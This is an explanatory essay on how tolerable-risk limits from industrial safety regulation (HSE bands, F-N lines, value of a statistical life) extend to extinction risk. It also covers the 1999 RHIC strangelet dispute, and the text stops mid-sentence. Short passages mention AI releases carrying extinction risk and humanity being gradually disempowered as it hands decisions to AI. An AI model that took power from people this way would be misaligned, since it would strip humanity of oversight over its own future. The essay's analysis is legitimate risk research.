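# Tolerable Risk of Existential Catastrophe: Setting Limits Where Counting Deaths Breaks Down

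## How tolerable risk is normally set, and what counts as an existential catastrophe

A tolerability criterion is a rule for how large a risk may be before an activity must stop or become safer. Regulators apply such rules to chemical plants, railways, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and define almost all of them in terms of deaths: the yearly chance that a given person dies, how often an accident kills a certain number of people, or how much it makes sense to spend to avoid one death. Much less has been written about what the limit should be for an activity that could kill everybody, or that could leave people alive but with no further say in humanity's future.

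Published answers to that question range from a limit of about 97% to limits below 10⁻²⁰, less than one chance in a hundred billion billion. The 97% limit applies to a single decision and counts the benefits to people now alive. The gap comes mostly from different premises about whose losses count, whether the risk recurs every year, and what the activity offers in return, so better data would not close it. The discussion below aims to trace each answer back to its premises, using terms that come mostly from ordinary safety regulation.

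### Risk to one person

Individual risk is the probability per year that an activity kills a given person. In 1999, about one UK resident in 16,800 died in a road accident, an average risk of roughly 6 in 100,000 for that year. The risk varies between people, and is higher for a motorcycle courier than for someone who rarely leaves the house.

Britain's limits on individual risk come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplaces and industrial sites. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks of death into three bands. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year to any member of the public is unacceptable when imposed for a wider social benefit. HSE would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. For workers the limit is 1 in 1,000. Below 1 in a million a year, for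 workers and public alike, the risk is "broadly acceptable" and HSE does not usually ask for further reductions. HSE justifies this lower limit by comparing it with the risk of death people already face, about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime, which an extra one in a million raises by one ten-thousandth. The average risk of death on the road falls in the middle band, not far below the upper limit for the public, and the risk of death from a domestic gas accident, 1 in 1,510,000 a year, falls just inside the bottom band.

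HSE says on its website that it still relies on the framework behind these figures, which it first published in 1988 and has not changed. An HSE page for inspectors, updated in June 2025, adds that the regulator is moving the framework onto web pages and does not intend to change its principles. HSE has always called the numbers guidelines to be used with common sense, and it concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". For example, construction workers in the late 1990s died at a rate of about 1 in 17,000 a year, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

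A risk in the middle band is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, a test known in Britain as ALARP. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a note for inspectors of major-hazard sites that HSE has since withdrawn, reduced the test to two questions for the operator, "What more could I do to reduce the risk?" and "Why have I not done it?" Cost is a good answer to the second question only if it is grossly disproportionate to the safety gained, so the operator has to spend well past the break-even point. A risk of 1 in 50,000 can therefore be illegal at one plant, where a cheap valve would halve it, and legal at another.

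### The price of a small risk

To compare costs with safety, regulators need to put a monetary value on reducing risk. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose a smoke alarm lowers its owner's risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, and the average person will pay £10 for it. A hundred thousand such people would pay £1 million in total and could expect one fewer death, so the VSL is £1 million. HSE used this figure in 2001, under the name "value of preventing a fatality", and doubled it for deaths from cancer. By 2008 the figure in the inspectors' note had risen to about £1.65 million.

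Suppose a plant has 200 neighbours, each with a 1 in 20,000 yearly risk of being killed by it, and a new containment wall would halve that risk for 20 years. The wall would prevent 200 × 20 × 1/40,000 = 0.1 expected deaths, worth £165,000 at the 2008 value, ignoring discounting. Under plain cost-benefit analysis, the operator should build the wall if it costs up to £165,000. HSE wanted that figure multiplied by a factor of at least 1, rising as the risk approaches the upper limit. The suggested maximum in the inspectors' note is 10, which would make the wall compulsory at any cost up to £1.65 million. According to the note, nobody had settled how the factor should rise to that maximum.

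The VSL is a price for tiny changes in risk. HSE warns that it is neither the worth of a real person's life nor the right compensation for losing one. If someone would pay £10 for a 1-in-100,000 cut in their risk of death, we can infer very little about what they would want in return for a 1-in-2 chance of death. Cost-benefit analysis on its own also sets no upper limit on risk, because any risk passes if the benefits are large enough. HSE objects that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood of the risk being realised". Its framework therefore sets an absolute limit at the top, grounded in each person's right to a certain level of protection, and lets costs and benefits dominate only lower down.

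However, HSE attached no number to "too extreme". The bans it described in 2001 covered a carcinogenic chemical, lead glazes in pottery, and the employment of under-18s and women of reproductive capacity in certain lead work.

### Accidents that kill many at once

A limit on individual risk takes no account of how many people share the risk. A plant that exposes each neighbour to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death a year passes the same test whether it has ten neighbours or ten million, although with ten million it would kill an average of a hundred people a year. Societal risk is meant to account for this. It is the risk of accidents that kill many people at once, and analysts judge it by both how often such accidents happen and how many people they kill. In the late 1990s, about one British rail passenger died per 43 million journeys. That risk is too small for an individual traveller to worry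 about, yet a single rail disaster can set off a political response that separate road deaths would not.

The usual tool here is the F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. "Or more" means that each accident counts at its own death toll and at every lower one. Football draws can be counted the same way. HSE's examples of low probabilities include the high-scoring draws in 10,148 English league matches: 118 ended 3–3, eleven ended 4–4 and one ended 5–5. So 130 matches had a draw with three or more goals a side (about 1 match in 78), 12 had four or more (about 1 in 850), and 1 had five. The curve for a chemical works uses deaths in place of goals and years in place of matches. A criterion line on the graph marks the limit, and a site fails if its curve rises above the line anywhere.

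HSE published a single point for such a line. An accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. In the decades before 2001, officials studied the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. The criterion comes from that decision, not from a theory of how bad it is to lose 50 people. HSE says that it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

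Judging accidents of other sizes requires drawing a line through the point and choosing its slope. In its note for inspectors, HSE assumed a slope of −1 on a graph with logarithmic scales, so that ten times the deaths means a tenth of the permitted frequency. The limit is then F = 0.01/N, where F is the permitted yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Accidents that kill 10 or more may happen no more than once in 1,000 years, and those that kill 500 or more no more than once in 50,000. A steeper slope would express an aversion to large disasters beyond the number of deaths in them. HSE reported that research had cast doubt on building such an aversion into the formula, and it told inspectors to use expected deaths. The slope is therefore also a value judgement, and it matters more as N grows, especially if the line is extended from Canvey Island to the whole human population.

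Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that the choice of a type of criterion may reflect a particular ethical viewpoint, which people rarely make explicit. This does little harm when 50 deaths are at stake, because the main ethical views give roughly similar advice, but their advice diverges when the risk is extinction.

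### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers brought the term "existential catastrophe" into use, applies it to events in which intelligent life that began on Earth either dies out early or survives but permanently loses most of what it could have become. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) covers both cases with a single definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

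In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves tests definitions of this sort one by one. She starts with "the extinction of the human species" and revises it for two reasons. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. And nothing terrible would have happened if our descendants evolved into another species with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being, or moved to other planets. Her revised definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

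Even the repaired definition leaves out cases that analysts worry about just as much. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns; an oppressive regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently; and climate change that permanently and greatly reduces how many people the Earth can support. To cover these, she widens the definition to any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, with extinction as the benchmark for "large".

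The wider definition can make it impossible to tell at the time whether an event is an existential catastrophe. If a dictatorship takes over the world and looks permanent but collapses after thirty years, the takeover may never have been one. Greaves therefore leans towards defining existential catastrophe by the loss of expected value, which people can assess at the time. She suggests that Ord's "potential", properly understood, amounts to the same thing.

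Another problem is that the benchmark works only for people who think premature extinction would be enormously bad, and not everyone does. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is worse for people who exist or will exist anyway, and it is unclear how much weight such a view gives to the generations that extinction would prevent. Greaves notes that people who doubt that extinction would be bad would still have reason to dread a permanent world tyranny, so they would need a different benchmark.

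Permanent disempowerment is a state in which people survive but have lost for good the ability to decide humanity's future. Unlike extinction, it need not kill anyone. If it killed no one, the measures described so far would not capture it, because it would add nothing to anyone's individual risk and put no point on an F-N curve. It also differs somewhat from Greaves's tyranny, in which most people live badly, because a disempowered humanity might live in comfort. Whether that would count as an existential catastrophe depends on how much of the future's value one thinks lies in people choosing it for themselves.

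### Yearly and one-time risks, estimates and bounds

"One in 10,000" can describe a yearly risk or a one-time risk. HSE's limits are hazard rates, meaning the probability per year that the harm happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard rate h, the chance that the event occurs within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T, so a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 accumulates to about 1% over a century, 10% over a thousand years and 63% over ten thousand. A one-time risk comes from a single step, such as a launch or the first run of an experiment, and stops growing once the step is over.

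Converting between a yearly limit and a limit per decision requires a number of years or a number of repetitions. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects limits from many industries, gives the American design target for bridges both ways: failure odds of about 1 in 4,300 over a 75-year life, or about 1 in 320,000 a year. It also lists the American limit for rocket launches, which is one in a million per launch for the most endangered member of the public. Someone who lived beside a site with a hundred launches a year could then face a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is HSE's upper limit. The post was compiled with research help from a language model, so its figures need checking against the standards themselves, though the bridge arithmetic is consistent. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, a yearly limit and a limit per decision may be the same limit under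 different assumptions about how long the activity continues, although people often quote them as if they conflicted.

A risk estimate is someone's best judgement of a probability, while a risk bound is a figure that the true probability is argued not to exceed. Suppose a new lift has made 3,000 trips without a serious fault. If the chance of a fault were above 1 in 1,000 per trip, a record that clean would occur less than 5% of the time, so the record supports a bound of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. An engineer who knows the cables and brakes might put the risk far lower, at 1 in 100 million. If the legal limit were 1 in a million, the bound would not make the lift too dangerous, because it would show only that 3,000 trips are too few to prove the lift safe.

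Regulators blur this distinction, mostly on purpose. HSE says that figures which depend on engineering judgement tend to be too high because engineers customarily build in caution, which moves an estimate some way towards a bound. For ordinary hazards, accident records eventually correct the error. No such record can exist for human extinction, so a published figure for that risk can be either a best guess or a deliberately loose upper bound, and the two can differ by many orders of magnitude without contradicting each other.

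## What the standard measures give when everyone could die

Suppose an activity has a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone, that this figure is a best estimate rather than a loose upper bound, and that 8.2 billion people are alive. No real activity has an agreed figure of this kind, but applying the standard measures to a single number shows how widely their results differ. By one measure the risk barely deserves a regulator's attention, and by another it is more than 10¹⁶ times too high.

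### Individual risk and expected deaths

Everyone alive would have the same individual risk, 1 in a million a year, because each person dies only if everyone does. That is HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk, and only a little above the risk from domestic gas in Britain. Below the boundary, HSE lets an operator show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable by following up-to-date codes, standards and good practice, without a case-specific demonstration, but an activity that could end humanity may well have no established good practice to follow.

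The Netherlands gave the same figure legal force in 2004 (Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, 2010, *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*). Analysts draw a contour around each hazardous plant, through the points where an unprotected person who never left would face a 1 in a million yearly risk of death from the plant. Authorities refuse permits that would put vulnerable buildings inside the contour. Analysts can't draw such a contour for the extinction risk because it is the same everywhere on Earth.

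Individual risk leaves out what happens to everyone else, as the comparison with gas shows. A risk of 1 in 1,510,000 a year, averaged over a British population of about 57 million, comes to about 38 deaths a year in scattered homes. The extinction risk would kill nobody in almost every year and then kill everybody, yet for any one person the two risks are nearly the same size.

This is partly because these limits are meant to ensure fairness. HSE bases its upper limit on each person's right to a certain level of protection, and Jonkman and colleagues describe the Dutch limit as protecting individuals from disproportionate exposure. A risk of extinction falls on everyone equally, so nobody bears an unfair share of it, although a few people may unfairly impose it on the rest.

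HSE never meant individual risk to settle such cases alone. It stepped up enforcement against landlords who skipped gas safety checks, even though the average risk of death from gas was in the bottom band, because it judged that public concern outweighed the low average. For major industrial sites, HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that the test of gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

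Expected deaths bring the number of people back in. Multiplying 1 in a million by 8.2 billion gives 8,200 expected deaths a year.

### Extending the F-N lines to the whole population

This activity has no small accidents, so the yearly frequency of killing at least one person, at least 50 people or all 8.2 billion is the same, 1 in a million. Its F-N curve is therefore a horizontal line that stops at the size of the population.

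The extinction risk is 200 times below HSE's published limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. It passes by this much because the limit counts extinction only as an accident that kills at least 50.

To judge the risk by the number of people it would actually kill, we have to extend the line from 50 deaths to the world's population, which is 164 million times larger. With the slope of −1 that HSE assumed for its inspectors, the permitted frequency falls by the same factor, from 1 in 5,000 to about 1.2 × 10⁻¹² a year, or once in 820 billion years. The assumed risk is 820,000 times higher.

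The Dutch rule for industrial sites sets a limit of 10⁻³/N² per installation per year. Officials devised it for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas, and later applied it to every site under the European Union's rules on major industrial hazards. For all 8.2 billion people, N² is about 6.7 × 10¹⁹, so the limit for extinction is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ a year. The assumed risk is about 7 × 10¹⁶ times that limit.

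| Deaths (N or more) | HSE line, 0.01/N per year | Dutch line, 0.001/N² per year | How many times stricter the Dutch line is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 100 |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 500 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹¹ | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10 million |
| 8.2 billion | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 82 billion |

Most of the gap in the last row comes from the slope. With a slope of −1, frequency multiplied by deaths is constant along the line, at 0.01 deaths a year on HSE's version. The line therefore allows at most the same expected deaths a year from an accident that could kill everyone as from one that could kill fifty, which is why analysts often call this slope risk-neutral. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, the American federal guidelines for dams also explain the slope as a constant yearly loss of life.

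Under the Dutch slope of −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people is tolerable only at a hundredth of the frequency. Frequency multiplied by the square of the deaths therefore stays constant along the limit. In effect, each death in an accident that kills N people counts N times. Human extinction, which would kill 8.2 billion people, then counts as much as 6.7 × 10¹⁹ separate deaths.

If HSE's published point is kept and only the slope changes to −2, the limit for extinction drops from 1.2 × 10⁻¹² to about 7 × 10⁻²¹. The Dutch limit is another 500 times lower because the Dutch line is already that much stricter at 50 deaths. The slope therefore accounts for about eight of the eleven orders of magnitude between the two limits, and the starting point for fewer than three. Even changing HSE's slope from −1 to −1.1 would make its limit for extinction more than six times stricter.

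Regulators also disagree about the limits for accidents of ordinary size. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* puts the spread between national upper limits at a factor of more than 100, and calls the Dutch limit so restrictive that its merits are questionable.

### Whether the extended lines mean anything

A line drawn for accidents that kill tens to thousands of people has little authority for events that kill eight orders of magnitude more. The Dutch line for industrial accidents doesn't carry over even to floods in the same country. Jonkman and colleagues estimated F-N curves for the Dutch dike rings, which are areas protected by a closed system of flood defences, assuming the defences met the safety standards of the day. For each ring, they calculated how far the industrial line would have to rise for the flood risk to be just acceptable. The constant in the industrial rule is 0.001,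 and the eight worst rings needed constants of 27 to 150. Their flood risk was therefore 27,000 to 150,000 times what the Dutch authorities' line for chemical plants allows, and the death tolls were mostly between 100 and 10,000.

These estimates were preliminary and rested partly on expert judgement, but rounding can't explain a gap that large. IJsselmonde, the worst case, had an estimated 1 in 4,000 yearly chance of a flood that would kill 1,341 people on average. For an industrial site that could kill that many people, the line is about 1 in 1.8 billion a year. Jonkman and colleagues point out that the Dutch apply similar criteria to very different sites despite large differences in the cost of making each one safer. The line is also a reference value, not a legal limit, so an authority that gives proper reasons may let a site exceed it.

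The reasons for a steep slope also weaken. Dutch policy justifies it by public aversion to large accidents, and Jonkman and colleagues note that many small accidents can pass almost unnoticed while a single large one can shock a nation. After extinction, nobody would be left to be shocked or to lose trust in the authorities. Weighing extinction more heavily than the sum of its deaths therefore requires a different argument, such as the loss of all later generations.

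Taken literally, the extended Dutch limit would also forbid everyday activities such as crossing the street. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, guesses that each crossing has a chance above 10⁻³⁰ of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe. He cites the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo that set off the First World War. If everyone alive crosses one street a day, that makes about 3 × 10¹² crossings a year and a combined chance of catastrophe above 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Even if only one in 100,000 of those catastrophes ended in extinction, the yearly risk of extinction from crossing streets would exceed the limit.

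The slope of −1 is better justified for very large accidents, because it follows from the principle that an expected death counts the same whatever the size of the accident. Anyone who accepts the principle can apply it to 8.2 billion people as easily as to 50. The figure of 0.01 expected deaths a year, however, comes from what ministers would tolerate around Canvey Island in return for the benefits of one cluster of industrial installations. An activity with a thousand times the benefits might reasonably be allowed a thousand times as many expected deaths, which would raise the limit for extinction from about 1.2 × 10⁻¹² to 1.2 × 10⁻⁹.

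A weaker conclusion needs no extrapolation. F-N curves count accidents that kill N *or more*, so an activity that could kill everyone also has to meet the limit at every smaller N. The Dutch limit at 1,000 deaths is 10⁻⁹ a year, so the assumed risk is a thousand times too high for accidents of a size the rule was plausibly meant to cover. On HSE's line, the same risk stays within the limit until N reaches 10,000. Anyone who accepts either line within its normal range can't consistently allow a looser limit for extinction than for the largest ordinary accident it covers.

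### Putting a price on everyone

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that American agencies value a life at about $10 million. Multiplying that by 8.2 billion people gives $82 quadrillion, or about 700 years of world output at about $117 trillion a year.

Part of the excess comes from applying an American figure to the whole world. The $10 million is about 118 times US yearly output per head, which is roughly $85,000. If people everywhere valued their lives at 118 times the world average output per head, the total would fall to 118 years of world output. Another part, as Jones notes, comes from comparing one year's output with the value of a life, which covers all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more. The total is about three times what the world would produce in 40 years at today's rate.

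Multiplying $10 million by 8.2 billion people misuses the measure, which holds only when people give up a small share of their money to remove a small risk of death. At Jones's figure, an American would pay $10 to remove a 1 in a million risk. For a 1 in 100 risk the sum is $100,000, which is more than a year's output per head. For certain death it is $10 million, the sum used in the multiplication. Almost nobody has that much, so the calculation no longer describes anything people could do.

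Because the assumed extinction risk is small, multiplying the VSL by the risk as well as the population gives a more sensible figure. By this measure, removing the risk would be worth at most $82 billion a year, or about 0.07% of world output. Economists who build spending models on the VSL, including Jones, use it this way.

Even this version depends on the VSL's assumptions that deaths are independent and that the people who pay expect most others to survive, and neither would hold in an extinction. HSE took its figure from the one the transport ministry used to appraise new road schemes. When a safer junction prevents a death, the other drivers live and can still spend the money they didn't put into safety. If one of them dies anyway, an heir gets what is left.

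Extinction would leave no heirs, so unspent money would be worth nothing to anyone, and people would lose one of their usual reasons to keep it. Extinction would also kill their children and friends. They might therefore pay much more than $10 to remove a 1 in a million chance of extinction, although they would pay only $10 to remove a 1 in a million chance of only their own death. We can't work out how much more from a figure based on road safety.

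### One trial and no lessons

Yearly limits work for chemical plants partly because there are many plants and many years. If a country had 1,000 sites that each just met HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 people, it would have an accident of that size about once every five years. If these accidents happened every six months instead, the estimates would be wrong, and officials could correct them.

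HSE built this kind of correction into its framework. A risk in the middle band is tolerable on the understanding that the operator will review it as knowledge and techniques improve, and the last stage of HSE's decision process is to consider what lessons the results offer. In 1993, four young people died while canoeing at Lyme Bay, and by 1996 Britain had a licensing system for adventure activities, although the historical risk was low. Jonkman and colleagues describe Dutch and other European policy on major hazards as strongly driven by accidents, such as the one at Bhopal in 1984, which killed an estimated 3,000 people.

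Estimates of extinction risk can't be corrected this way, because no one would survive the first accident to revise them. Near misses may help where the activity can fail in smaller ways first, but the flat F-N curve assumed here describes an activity without smaller failures. The average of 8,200 deaths a year would never appear in any record. If the estimate of 1 in a million were too low by a factor of a thousand, the probability of a century without an extinction would still be about 90%.

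Another problem is that these limits each cover a single site. HSE's point applies to one major industrial activity, and the Dutch rule to one installation. A regulator can judge each plant on its own and add up the deaths afterwards because separate plants mostly endanger different people. But extinction risks all fall on the same population, and a limit on each one does not limit their total. Häggström makes this argument about the release of new AI models. If a 2% risk were acceptable for one release, it would presumably be acceptable for the next release and for those of rival companies too. At 2% per release, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

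### Losses that are not deaths

All of these measures count the deaths of people who are alive. Someone who will never be born has no individual risk, can't appear on an F-N curve and isn't willing to pay anything. HSE lists the fear of affecting future generations irreversibly among the concerns that might deserve extra weight, but says that no generally agreed weights exist. The choice of weight could matter more than anything else in the calculation, since counting the 10¹⁶ potential future people Bostrom estimates would raise the expected toll from 8,200 to 10 billion.

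Permanent disempowerment can go undetected by the standard measures because it need not kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people might keep prospering while they gradually hand over more decisions, with no accident to record. A cost-benefit analysis might even recommend the change, because it would count prosperity as a benefit and put no price on the lost influence.

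### Expected deaths as a minimum

Some analysts still use expected deaths as a minimum estimate of the harm from extinction. The physicist Adrian Kent did so in the dispute over particle colliders. Häggström multiplies a 1 in a million risk by 8 billion people and gets 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Extinction would kill everyone now alive and cause other losses too, so a risk that is too high when only those deaths count would also be too high when the other losses count.

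The method has support in ordinary safety regulation. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that F-N lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions, and proposed minimising the average harm from accidents instead. Suppose one site's curve follows HSE's line exactly from 1 death to 1,000, so the site just passes, with about 0.075 expected deaths a year. Another site can have only one kind of accident, which kills 1,000 people and has a frequency of 1.1 in 100,000 a year. The second site fails by 10%, though it has only 0.011 expected deaths a year. Jonkman and colleagues accept that the lines are hard to derive from any theory of rational choice, but defend them as tools that have worked in practice. That defence does not apply to extinction, where there is no track record.

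Häggström does not treat the 8,000 deaths as decisive. Multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs every ordinary consideration, however unlikely that reward is. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that any theory must accept one of three uncomfortable options. It can be reckless, and accept a certain loss of any size to avoid a minute chance of something enormously worse. It can be timid, and at some point give too little weight to how much worse the outcome gets. Or it can reject the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

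The objection is much weaker at a probability of 1 in a million than at 10⁻²⁰. Regulators already act on probabilities of 1 in a million, and the 8.2 billion people counted already exist. The objection becomes serious when the probabilities are far smaller or the losses include trillions of possible people, and the minimum involves neither.

However, the argument for a minimum assumes that the other consequences of extinction are not good. Someone who expects future lives to contain more suffering than happiness could think that extinction also prevents harm, and for them 8,200 expected deaths a year might overstate the loss. Other people may think a death is less bad when it leaves no one to grieve.

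People who accept the minimum still have to decide how many expected deaths a year are tolerable before they can set a limit. Dividing that number by the population gives the highest tolerable annual probability. One expected death a year corresponds to a limit of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a hundred correspond to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. A society that accepted the original 1 in a million would be accepting 8,200 expected deaths a year for the sake of the activity. That could be reasonable if the activity had benefits to match. Countries keep their roads open, for example, although roads kill more than a million people a year worldwide.

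## The particle collider dispute and the first derived limit

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which some people feared would destroy the Earth. The collider would smash gold nuclei together to recreate the matter that filled the universe just after the Big Bang. Physicists who defended it published upper bounds on the chance of a catastrophe, and Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, asked how small such a bound would have to be to be acceptable. Arthur Compton had reportedly used a limit of three in a million for the first atomic bomb tests, but Kent could not see how anyone had calculated it. Kent used ordinary safety policy to derive his own limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² a year if the lives of future generations count.

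The dispute began when an article about RHIC in March 1999 drew many worried letters to *Scientific American*, according to the magazine's *The Safety of Strangelets*. The July issue printed one from a reader who asked whether the collisions could make tiny black holes that would devour the planet. In his reply, the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed the black holes but brought up another hypothetical object, the strangelet, which he compared to ice-nine, a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999) reported that the *Sunday Times* in London then ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", and that Brookhaven replied that there was "no chance" of a disaster. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the scenarios.

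The panel dealt with two of the three scenarios quickly, but strangelets were harder to rule out. Gravity in a RHIC collision would be at most about 10⁻²² of the strength needed to form a black hole. In the second scenario, a collision would tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Comparable collisions between cosmic rays have already happened about 10⁴⁷ times in the region of space from which the effects would have reached us by now. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the panel put the risk below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

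### How a strangelet could destroy the Earth

Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists have speculated that matter also containing a third kind, the strange quark, could be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet would be a small lump of this matter, but nobody has found one.

A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would gather a cloud of electrons and sit in the surrounding material like an unusually heavy nucleus. A negatively charged one would attract an ordinary nucleus and absorb it. This would make the strangelet positive, but it could capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that the strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram.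 It might then convert the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius, possibly in an explosion like a supernova.

For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to come to rest, the lumps would have to be negatively charged, and a collider would have to be able to make them. The Brookhaven panel thought each condition unlikely, especially the last, because strangelets would be cold and fragile and heavy-ion collisions are extremely hot. In the revised version of the panel's paper, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues mention a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace. One production model gave a chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ that RHIC would ever make a small negative strangelet, and they considered even that a generous overestimate.

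However, the theory of quarks is too hard to solve for anyone to calculate the properties of strange matter reliably. Both groups of physicists therefore looked for similar collisions that had already happened in nature.

### What the Moon and the supernovae rule out

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them iron nuclei or heavier. They have struck the Moon for about five billion years because it has no atmosphere to stop them, and its soil contains iron. The Brookhaven panel calculated that iron nuclei have collided there about 10²⁸ times at or above the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator. If such collisions often made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

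The comparison is imperfect because a strangelet made in RHIC's head-on collisions could emerge almost at rest, while one made by a cosmic ray hitting the stationary Moon would fly on at high speed and probably break up before it stopped. To allow for this, Jaffe and colleagues discounted the lunar collisions by a factor of a million. That leaves the equivalent of 10²² collisions without a disaster, which suggests a chance of at most about 10⁻²² per collision. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ over ten years.

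This bound assumes that iron is a fair substitute for gold, and that lower energies are at least as dangerous as RHIC's. If only collisions at RHIC's full energy count, the bound weakens to 10⁻⁵. If lower energies count but the nuclei must be about as heavy as gold, it is 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the collisions must match RHIC in both respects, the Moon gives no limit.

Dar and colleagues at CERN avoided the problem of speed by looking at cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. A few of these collisions are nearly head-on, as at RHIC. A slow strangelet from one of them would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas collapsed into a new star, then consume the star and set off something like a supernova. A typical galaxy has only a few supernovae per thousand years. They argued that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half, so the chance per collision must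 be below 10⁻¹⁹. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the bound for RHIC is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years. If strangelets consumed stars too slowly to cause an explosion, the bound would be up to a hundred times weaker.

This argument has a gap too. A strangelet might survive for longer than a ten-millionth of a second but for much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. It could then come to rest and start growing at RHIC, but it would decay harmlessly in space. Jaffe and colleagues concede that, under enough pessimistic assumptions, observation alone provides no fully satisfactory limit. They conclude that worst-case reasoning is a trap, because it has to distort the laws of physics to keep the danger possible.

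### The wording that the panel withdrew

The panel claimed more for these bounds in its first report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999). It wrote that cosmic rays offered "ample reassurance" about strangelets, and that two of the weaker lunar cases, with bounds then put at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, still left "a comfortable margin of error". The second bound is consistent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth.

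Kent offered a guess in 2015 about how this happened. The panel had asked how many strangelets the Moon would have received if RHIC were expected to make one. In the weakest of these cases the answer was about 10,000, so the Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against near-certain disaster. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have received about one strangelet on average. It would then have had about a 37% chance of receiving none, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

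The panel also described the supernova bound as "a factor of 10⁸ below the value required for the safety of RHIC". The "value required" was roughly the one at which RHIC would be expected to make a dangerous strangelet within its ten-year life. Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At their bound, the machine would make one dangerous strangelet on average in that time, so the Earth would more likely than not be destroyed by the end of it.

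After Kent criticised the report, the panel removed these phrases. In the revised paper, Jaffe and colleagues thank him for correspondence on risk analysis and decline to say what upper limit on the probability would be acceptable. They base the case for safety on physical arguments, which they had always thought sufficient. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. He understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

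### Kent's derivation

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2000) appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2004 and was corrected in 2015. Kent starts with a rule for interpreting upper bounds on risk. If someone shows only that a risk is no greater than some figure, we should ask whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk was exactly that figure. If not, the bound alone isn't enough reassurance.

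The rule doesn't treat the bound as an estimate of the risk. Kent accepts that the true risk at RHIC may well be zero, and he leaves open whether theory alone is enough to show that the collider is safe. He objects only to the claim that the bounds are sufficient without theory.

The second step is to multiply by the number of people, then about six billion. A probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ sounds tiny, and Kent notes that a typical American faces a similar chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But 2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ is 120 expected deaths. The other bounds look like this on the same calculation:

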